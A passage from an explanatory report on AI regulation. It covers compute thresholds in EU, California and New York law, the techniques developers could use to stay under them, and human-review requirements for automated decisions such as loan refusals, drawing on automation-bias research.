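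Compute also predicts capability. Under the relationship that Pistillo and Villalobos use, doubling the compute cuts a model's test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, by about 10% on average. But a model that predicts text better is not always more dangerous, just as a larger loan is not always riskier for a bank.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that outsiders have some chance of noticing large training runs because they need a lot of electricity and specialised chips. But Ansari points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent way to check them.

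### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect against theft and hacking | Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Publish a transparency report, report incidents within 15 days | In force |
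| California, large developers | The same, plus over $500 million in yearly revenue | Also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same two cutoffs | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 | Report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

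Illinois has also enacted a law on advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026).

#### The EU presumption and the power to designate

The EU presumes that a model above its 10^25 threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, but the developer may argue that its model is an exception. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the underlying test is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

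The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The act's criteria include the model's size, benchmark results and reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have high impact on the market. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, the Commission has broad leeway to decide which models count as the most advanced.

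Officials can spot a powerful model below the threshold more easily than antitrust officials can spot a small merger, because anyone can test a model once it is on sale, though an unreleased model is much harder to find.

Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

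A lower compute threshold, 10^23, helps identify general-purpose models, whose developers have lighter duties such as complying with copyright law. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines providers general purpose AI models* applies it to models that can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

#### The one-third rule

Many companies start with someone else's model and train it further. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, such a company generally becomes the provider of a new model if its further training uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says this rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training is part of the same model's lifecycle.

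If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modifier's cutoff is a third of that, or 10^25. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines replace it with the relevant legal threshold, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a systemic-risk model, that threshold is 10^25, so the cutoff falls to about 3.3 × 10^24. A modifier without the original figure therefore gets a stricter limit, much as Zalando's poor records led the Commission to count all its visitors.

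Two unrelated firms can together exceed the rule's one-third threshold without either exceeding it alone, for example if one adds 20% to the original compute and the other then adds another 20%. The Commission could still decide that the result is a significantly different model, because it treats the one-third figure as indicative.

#### The revenue line in California and New York

California and New York use compute to decide which models are covered and revenue to decide which developers have heavier duties. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the California act, defines both cutoffs in nearly the same words as the amended bill published by the New York State Senate. Revenue means gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates, so a company can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

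Revenue measures a developer's ability to pay for compliance but is a poor guide to its model's risk. A laboratory that raises $3 billion from investors and sells nothing has no revenue, so it has only the lighter duties even if it trains the largest model in the world. A company whose sales jump from $300 million to $5 billion during 2026 does not become a large developer until 2027. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in the act, finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

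Smaller developers have light duties. Their transparency reports list details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but no test results. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue.

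Bargaining also shaped the cutoffs. To answer opponents, California's lawmakers raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute line, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. New York first classed developers as large only if they had spent over $100 million on training compute, then adopted California's revenue test. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) describes that alignment as a condition of the governor's approval.

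### Four ways to need less training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques, all with ordinary commercial uses, that let a developer build a more capable model while staying under a compute threshold. They wrote when the 2023 US executive order was still in force, and later laws have closed some of the gaps.

| Technique | Estimated effect | EU line | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
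| Fine-tuning | Moves compute to a later stage | Counts the compute | Count the compute |
| Model reuse | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Ignores the saving | Ignore the saving |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% less | Counts the sum, ignores the saving | Count the sum, ignore the saving |
| More compute at the time of use | About 100 times less, and more in maths and coding | Ignores it | Ignore it |

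#### Fine-tuning

Developers first train a model on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it on a smaller, specialised one. Fine-tuning usually uses less than 1% as much compute as the first stage. But a developer could stop the first stage at 9 × 10^25 operations, call another 3 × 10^25 of general training "fine-tuning", and claim the model is under the 10^26 threshold.

The 2023 order didn't say whether fine-tuning counted. The EU act counts all compute meant to improve a model before release, and both state laws expressly include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The state definitions are less clear when two companies train the same model. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 more, the total passes 10^26. It is debatable whether either company is a "frontier developer", because that definition depends on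 how much computing power the developer itself used.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one round or several. They base this threshold on the smallest improvement in test loss that they consider statistically reliable, about 2%. If loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15, that improvement requires 14.4% more compute. By the same formula, the EU's one-third allowance lets a modifier reduce loss by about 4% without becoming a provider.

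A percentage cutoff can miss efficient fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved some abilities with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, so the 15% line is better at catching disguised retraining than dangerous new abilities.

#### Model reuse

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher" model. Because the teacher has already refined this material, the student needs less training to reach a given standard. Two related methods, kickstarting and reincarnation, reuse earlier models that learned by trial and error.

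The savings vary widely. Orca, a distilled language model, used about a tenth of the compute of the ChatGPT model it learned from. A kickstarted program matched one trained from scratch in roughly a tenth of the steps. Reincarnation saved a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the earlier model, but only 2 to 5 when the aim was to beat it. In another set of distillation experiments, the best saving was 60%, or a factor of 2.5. A factor of ten is therefore near the upper end of the range rather than typical, and it depends on having a strong teacher.

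Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 operations, keeps it private and sells a student model trained with 5 × 10^24. The student is below the EU threshold. The EU act counts the compute used to generate the student's training data but doesn't address the compute used to train the teacher. In California, a company that trained a private teacher with more than 10^26 operations would still be a frontier developer, and a large one would have to report on risks from the teacher's internal use. It would not have to publish a transparency report for the student. A company that trains a student on the public answers of a competitor's model might have none of these duties.

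New York's lawmakers had seen this problem, and an earlier bill text from the New York State Senate covered any model made by distilling a frontier model. Mondaq's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the cutoff for such models as $5 million in compute costs. The final law dropped that clause when it adopted California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

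Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either regulating every student model whose teacher exceeds the compute threshold or dividing the threshold by ten for reused models. The first option is easier to justify because it doesn't depend on an uncertain estimate of the compute saved, but a regulator would need to know which teacher the developer used.

#### Model expansion

A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding untrained parts and continuing the training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. In published experiments, this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute. The 76% result came from an image model. Language models saved about 22% to 60%, but they were tiny by current standards, so the savings may not be the same for a leading model today.

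A developer that enlarges a small model could also try to stay under the EU threshold by counting each stage of training separately. If it uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train the small model and 6 × 10^24 to enlarge it, each stage is under the threshold of 10^25, but the total is 1.3 × 10^25. This shouldn't work, because the EU AI Act counts cumulative compute. Expansion can still keep a model under the threshold, though, because it takes less compute than training a similar model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest saving.

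#### More compute at the time of use

A model also uses compute whenever it answers, and a developer can have it use more by letting it reason longer or attempt a problem many times. If a model solves a hard coding problem on 5% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 99.4%, and the user gets the right program if a test can pick it out. The gain is smaller for an essay, because no simple test identifies the best version.

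Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In maths and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute per answer can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. They warn that the amount of training compute replaced varies between tasks.

Unlike the other three techniques, this one needs no further training. Customers can also use it after the developer has accurately reported its training compute.

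### A model under 10^25 that matches one above it

Suppose a developer trains two hypothetical models, A with 4 × 10^24 operations, below the EU line, and B with 2 × 10^25, above it. In one maths benchmark that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, ten times as many attempts improved results as much as five times the training compute. On similar problems, A with ten attempts should do about as well as B with one.

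One rule of thumb is that the compute a model normally uses per token (a fragment of a word) grows with the square root of its training compute, starting from about 10^11 operations for a model trained with 10^24.

| | Model A, ten attempts | Model B, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Compute per token of one attempt | 2 × 10^11 | 4.5 × 10^11 |
| Compute per token of the final answer | 2 × 10^12 | 4.5 × 10^11 |
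| Presumed systemic risk in the EU | No | Yes |

Staying under the compute threshold saves 1.6 × 10^25 operations in training but adds about 1.6 × 10^12 operations for every token of an answer. The added operations cancel the saving after roughly 10 trillion tokens, or 10 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. A popular chatbot might reach that total quickly, so its owner would use less compute overall by training the larger model. A company that sells a few million expensive answers a year, for example to drug designers or hackers, would never reach it.

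Avoidance would thus cost least for specialised products with few users, which are also less likely to meet the EU's alternative test of 10,000 business users. Pistillo and Villalobos would close the gap by converting the extra compute per answer into equivalent training compute. That would move A to 2 × 10^25, but a regulator would have to know how customers use the model.

### Splitting a training run

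A developer can train one model across several data centres. Each centre trains a copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the centres periodically exchange their updates to the model. Companies already do this openly, because few sites have enough electricity for the largest training runs. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that a developer could hide a training run by splitting it across chips rented from several cloud companies. They call this compute structuring, after the crime of splitting cash deposits to avoid bank reporting. Newer algorithms cut the communication this requires by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough.

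Splitting a training run doesn't lower its legal compute total. Under the EU act, four parts of 5 × 10^24 operations still add up to 2 × 10^25, and New York's definition of a person includes a group acting in concert. To evade a threshold, the developer would have to conceal the total or report it falsely, so splitting helps only if officials depend on cloud companies to notice large runs. None of the three laws in force or about to take effect requires cloud companies to report them.

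Detection is possible in principle. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and Ansari's hardware paper reports that software has identified AI training from signals such as power use with 95% accuracy in cooperative tests. But each company sees only the computing done on its own chips. Investigators could look for groups of chips that regularly exchange large amounts of data with the same outside addresses, but Kryś and colleagues think this would be difficult unless cloud companies shared information.

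A developer could also make the pattern fainter by synchronising copies of the model less often. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised its copies only once every 38 minutes, and its developers could have lengthened the interval further. Electricity use is harder to hide because the largest training runs need well over 100 megawatts, but power records alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt such a split.

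### Nvidia and the export limits

Chip exports, a related field, provide a clear example of companies designing products around a published threshold. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that reached both of two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia's A100 chip reached both. Within weeks the company offered the A800, which had the same processing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the threshold of 600, and this was enough to avoid the restriction. Nvidia later sold the H800, a version of its next chip with data exchange similarly slowed.

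A year later the department replaced the data-exchange limit with limits on total processing performance and on performance per unit of chip area, which covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a total processing performance of 2,368, about 1% below one of the new cutoffs, 2,400. Its chip area was large enough to keep it under the per-area limits.

The H20 was much slower at training than Nvidia's best chips but had more memory bandwidth than the H100, which helps a model produce answers. A limit aimed mainly at processing power therefore allowed a chip that was good at running models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20, citing the chip's memory and data-exchange speeds. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences.

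Designing a weaker chip to meet a published limit is lawful, and part of the reduction in performance was real. The government took about a year to make each correction, and Nvidia could sell the redesigned chip in the meantime. The individual licence requirement for the H20 resembles the EU's power to designate one model, and it worked without a new numerical limit. But officials could see what Nvidia had changed because chip specifications are public, and they have no comparable record of a private training run.

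### Has a developer avoided a compute line on purpose?

Pistillo and Villalobos describe how developers could use these techniques to escape a law, but don't name any that did. Kryś and colleagues don't report any cases of a hidden split run. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that developers aren't evading the thresholds, because they report their own compute and often don't publish it.

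The incentive to stay under a compute threshold is strongest for developers that would otherwise exceed it only slightly. A developer that planned to use 1.14 × 10^25 operations could stop at 10^25 and end up with a test loss only about 2% higher. Pistillo and Villalobos put the price of a 10^26 run at $100 million, and at that rate stopping early would also save about $1.4 million. Staying under 10^25 instead of training at 10^26 would raise the loss by about 41%, which a company competing to have the best model wouldn't accept just to avoid writing reports.

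Bunching would be difficult to measure. Only dozens of models are near the EU line, and outside estimates of their compute may be too rough to distinguish 9 × 10^24 from 1.1 × 10^25. Regulators could require exact figures from every developer above 10^24 and check whether models cluster just under 10^25. They would also need records from cloud companies, since a developer willing to hide part of a run would leave it out of its report.

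### Is compute still a good first filter?

The best argument for a compute threshold is that it is easy to apply. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 with models above 10^24. A regulator could examine those few in detail and ignore other developers. Testing every model for dangerous abilities would take far more work, and developers would learn whether they were covered only after building the model.

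Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are shortsighted because the link between compute and risk is unstable. Better data, better algorithms and extra compute when the model is used can all make it more capable without increasing its training compute. That year, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a 10^26 threshold, and asked whether lawmakers should look at a system's actual risks instead.

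Research since then has narrowed the disagreement. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys both sides. One group, led by Erben, defends the EU threshold and proposes ways to measure and update it. Another, which includes Pistillo, defends compute thresholds as practical but also wants evaluations and monitoring after release. Watson would replace compute with a weighted set of factors. Ansari concludes that compute is useful for initial screening but isn't enough on its own, particularly now that models gain so much ability at the time of use.

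That conclusion fits the evidence on the four techniques. Hooker's objection is strong against a law that exempts every model below the threshold, as the state laws nearly do. It is weaker against the EU's law, because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Designation will work only if officials regularly test those models, since their developers don't have to report that a small model has turned out to be unusually capable.

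The compute threshold also needs updating. According to Ansari's hardware paper, the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, or 16-fold in two years. A developer that was at 10^24 in late 2024 and kept pace would be at 1.6 × 10^25 now, above the EU threshold but still far behind the leading developers. The Commission can change the EU figure by delegated act, which is faster than passing new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

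Erben's group recommends raising the EU threshold to 10^26, which would exempt many ordinary models. The change would also make distillation a more useful way to avoid the threshold. If a student model needs a tenth of its teacher's compute, the student of a 10^26 model takes about 10^25 to train, which is at or near the current threshold but only a tenth of the proposed one. The Commission could safely raise the threshold for models trained from scratch if it kept 10^25 for students of larger models and required developers to name the teacher.

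## AI decisions: when a person must review, and whether the review works

Compute thresholds determine which AI developers answer to regulators, but rules for AI that makes decisions about individuals, such as loan or job applicants, mostly have no numerical threshold. Whether they apply depends on how much a person took part in the decision. An applicant has rights such as an explanation or a second look if software decided alone, but may have none of them if a person took part.

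A company can therefore avoid these rules by placing an employee between the software and the applicant. That is fair if the employee really makes the decision. The FDA's test for clinical software depends only on whether a clinician could check the advice, while most of the laws below depend on whether somebody actually checked it.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union divided the rule into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

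The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked what data the company held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

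On that argument, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything, and the lender generally couldn't explain a score it had bought. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score almost always leads banks to refuse a loan. Such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a national law with safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

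Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that a bank employee's signature doesn't protect the scoring company if the employee nearly always follows the score. But the ruling gives no figure for "strongly", and Mondaq notes that its practical meaning is unclear. If staff approved one low-scoring applicant in five, the rule might not apply. A bank could therefore approve a few more low scorers to avoid the rule.

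The ruling helps less when a bank calculates its own score, because no second company is involved and the employee's role becomes decisive. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain replaced Article 22 with a looser rule on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 as a move from a general ban with exceptions to general permission with safeguards. A decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it. Chambers, a legal directory, says meaningful involvement in practice requires a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it.

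British lenders may now let software refuse most loans, so they gain less from falsely claiming that a person reviewed the decision. The claim would only free them from safeguards such as telling applicants about the decision and letting them contest it. Even so, the British data protection regulator's draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

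California's rules for businesses take effect on January 1, 2027. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output without human involvement. Under the test for involvement, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules don't apply to a business that meets this test. A business that fails it must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

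Colorado's law starts on the same day. In May 2026, it replaced a broader 2024 AI act that had not yet taken effect. The new act covers lending, jobs, housing, insurance and health care, among other areas, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). In *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the start.

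Colorado's trigger is wider than California's. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a tool is covered even if it doesn't make the decision on its own, as long as its output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a de minimis factor and affects the outcome. After a refusal, the company must explain the tool's role, let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review.

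Regulators then had to decide how small a factor must be to count as de minimis. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards in August. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its effect is trifling or incidental, regardless of whether other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, it may be de minimis if other information played a significantly larger role. Both standards presume that the output influenced the decision if a reviewer saw it and the decision agrees with it. The law firm Fisher Phillips gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list of applicants and hires from the top.

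The department chose Standard 2 in its October draft. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomed that choice for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce but criticized the presumption. It also applies when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same answer as the software, so Crenshaw argues that the rule "penalizes accuracy". Agreement doesn't prove influence, but the presumption only requires the company, which has the records, to show how it decided. The department does not appear to have issued the final rules by early December.

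### One refused loan

Suppose someone applies for an $18,000 car loan. The lender's own software predicts how likely the applicant is to repay and recommends refusal. California is a poor place to test this case, because its privacy law exempts much of the financial data that lenders hold. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) points out that Colorado's act reaches data sets that California's rules exempt. The result under Article 22 and under Colorado's draft depends on what a loan officer does next:

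| What the officer does | EU, Article 22 | Colorado, Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the software sends the refusal | Covered | Covered |
| Sees only the score and clicks "confirm" | Covered, because the officer adds nothing | Covered, because the officer saw no other information |
| Sees the score and a summary of income and debts, then clicks "confirm" after ten seconds | Should be covered, but hard to prove | The lender has a good chance of escaping |
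| Reads the file for ten minutes and then decides | Not covered | Not covered |

In the third row, a nominal reviewer can take the decision out of scope. Under the August text of Standard 2, a lender can rebut the presumption with evidence that the officer independently reviewed substantial other information, that the outcome fits that information, and that the officer had the authority and knowledge to decide. A job description and a training certificate are enough to show authority and knowledge. The outcome will nearly always fit the income and debts on the screen, because the software calculated its score from them. The remaining question is whether the officer thought about those figures, and the evidence for that is the lender's own log.

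At ten seconds each, one officer could confirm 300 refusals a day in 50 minutes, which would let the lender avoid explaining any of them.

Standard 1 would have been harder to satisfy with paperwork. Its examples of useful evidence include an independent judgement the officer recorded before seeing the software's output. A time-stamped note like this takes little effort to write and is hard to fake afterwards.

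Colorado is also stricter about the later review than about the earlier one. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the person who reviews a refusal at the applicant's request must consider primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. According to Seyfarth, another law firm, the August draft calls for this reviewer, where feasible, to be independent of the first decision-maker and able to work without the tool. But an applicant can demand that review only if the software materially influenced the refusal, so a ten-second check at the start can deprive the applicant of it.

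### The EU AI Act's list and its exemption

The EU AI Act approaches the same decisions from the software's purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. A system on the list is exempt under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also do one of the following:

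- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- do preparatory work for an assessment

A program that translates job applications into English could qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks the applicants could not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, so the car-loan software is high-risk no matter how carefully the officer checks it. The exemption is much harder to abuse than the Colorado test because adding a human reviewer doesn't change what the software does.

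The company that develops the system, called the provider, judges whether the exemption applies, as a bank does when it rates its own models. It must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and give the document to national authorities on request. To claim the exemption, it might describe a ranking tool as one that "organises" applications, much as medical software makers adjust their statements of intended use.

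Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, at least two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

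Apart from that rule, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to review each decision, and it sets no minimum time or accuracy for those who do. A lender could comply by providing a well-designed override button, even if nobody used it. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys.

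### What reviewers do with the software's advice

All of these laws assume that a person with the authority to disagree will sometimes do so for good reasons. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the five very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

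Training may not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. All could consult advice from GPT-4o, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. The experiment was small and used invented patients, but the doctors were free to ignore the advice, so their position was probably quite similar to a loan officer's.

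Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran larger experiments with the public in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). About 1,400 people solved reasoning puzzles, some with a chatbot secretly set to give right answers on some puzzles and wrong answers on others. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. People who consulted it accepted about four in five of its wrong answers. Paying for correct answers and giving immediate feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. Solving puzzles online is very different from reviewing decisions at a bank, but professional reviewers seldom get immediate feedback either, and a loan officer almost never learns that someone the bank refused would have repaid.

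The effort it takes to disagree with an AI also affects how many of its errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures that AI had extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. People who had to correct every error they flagged accepted more wrong figures than people who only had to flag them. Many workplaces similarly let reviewers agree with one click but require a written explanation to disagree.

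Reviewers can also have too little time to disagree. In 2023, Patrick Rucker of The Capitol Forum and Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used software to compare each claim's diagnosis with a list of tests it accepted for that diagnosis. The software passed mismatches to company doctors to deny. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was simple sorting software that sped up payment and didn't deny anyone care because it was used after treatment, but patients could still have to pay for the tests.

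The Cigna doctors had the credentials and authority that most of these laws require, but they didn't look at the evidence. Of these three elements, only looking at the evidence goes unrecorded unless someone measures it. The Cigna system wasn't AI in the current sense, and the doctors weren't misled by persuasive advice.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that requiring oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed system, because officials can point to the human safeguard, and shifts blame from those who chose the system to the employee who operates it. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, before using either.

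This argument is convincing against policies that treat having a reviewer as proof of safety. It doesn't show that removing the reviewer would be better, and some reviewers do catch errors.

### Where review helped

The best natural test comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

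Unlike the Cigna doctors, who skipped the case details, hotline staff had spoken to the caller and could search the family's records, so they had grounds for doubting the algorithm's score. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) later studied the same county and estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions cut the gap to 9 points. This shows that staff were exercising judgement, though it doesn't prove that each decision was more accurate.

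Sweden has tried a cutoff for human review in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every X-ray. In the MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång, software scored each X-ray from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. Among about 106,000 women, this method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual two readings, and cut the number of readings by 44%. The false alarm rate was almost the same. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the cutoff. Still, the trial shows that less human review can go with better results if the remaining review goes to the right cases.

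These successes fit a wider pattern. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together improved results when people alone were better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI alone was better. A reviewer is therefore most useful when they have information the software lacks. As the software improves at a task, a reviewer who sees only the same data has less to add.

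Making reviewers think before they accept the software's answer, for example by deciding first on their own, is also an inexpensive way to get more from them. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. People liked them least, so a company that lets staff choose will probably end up with something else. Colorado's Standard 1 explicitly rewarded such designs.

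### What a low catch rate does to a cutoff

In the formula V* = c / (p × r × k), a lower catch rate r raises V*, the size at which review becomes worth its cost. Suppose a ten-minute review of a refused loan costs $15 (c), 5% of refusals are wrong (p), and a wrong refusal costs the applicant 10% of the loan (k), for instance through higher interest elsewhere.

| Share of wrong refusals that the reviewer catches | Loan size at which review pays |
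|---|---|
| 60% | $5,000 |
| 20% | $15,000 |
| 5% | $60,000 |
| 0.5% | $600,000 |
| 0% | Never |

The value of r in the second row is close to the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers. A regulator who assumed that reviewers would reject 60% of wrong answers, when they actually rejected 20%, would set the cutoff at a third of the right level. When a doctor spends 1.2 seconds on a claim, r must be close to zero, and if it is zero, no cutoff is right.

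Better software makes this worse, because people miss a larger share of rare errors than common ones. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. If improved software cuts wrong refusals from 5% to 0.5%, the cutoff in the top row should rise from $5,000 to $50,000. If the reviewer's catch rate also drops from 60% to 30%, the cutoff should rise to $100,000.

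A very quick review costs so little that it can pass the formula even if it catches few errors. A ten-second glance costs 25 cents at the same wage, and if it catches 0.5% of wrong refusals, it is worth its cost on loans above $10,000. On the $18,000 car loan, the net benefit is 20 cents for the glance and $39 for the full review.

But the formula omits what the glance replaces, which is the applicant's right to a proper review when software decides alone. If one in ten wrongly refused applicants asks for that review, and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, the lender corrects 6% of its wrong refusals. The glance corrects 0.5%, so applicants would be twelve times as likely to get a wrong refusal corrected with no reviewer at the start as with a nominal one. Green's complaint about false safeguards therefore holds even when the safeguard catches some errors.

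Any organisation can measure r. Airports do it by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans and counting how many the screeners spot. A lender could add a few refusals that it knows to be wrong to each officer's queue. A job description and a click of approval would be much less likely to satisfy a law that required this figure than one that required reviewers to have authority and training.

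### When an AI agent has to ask

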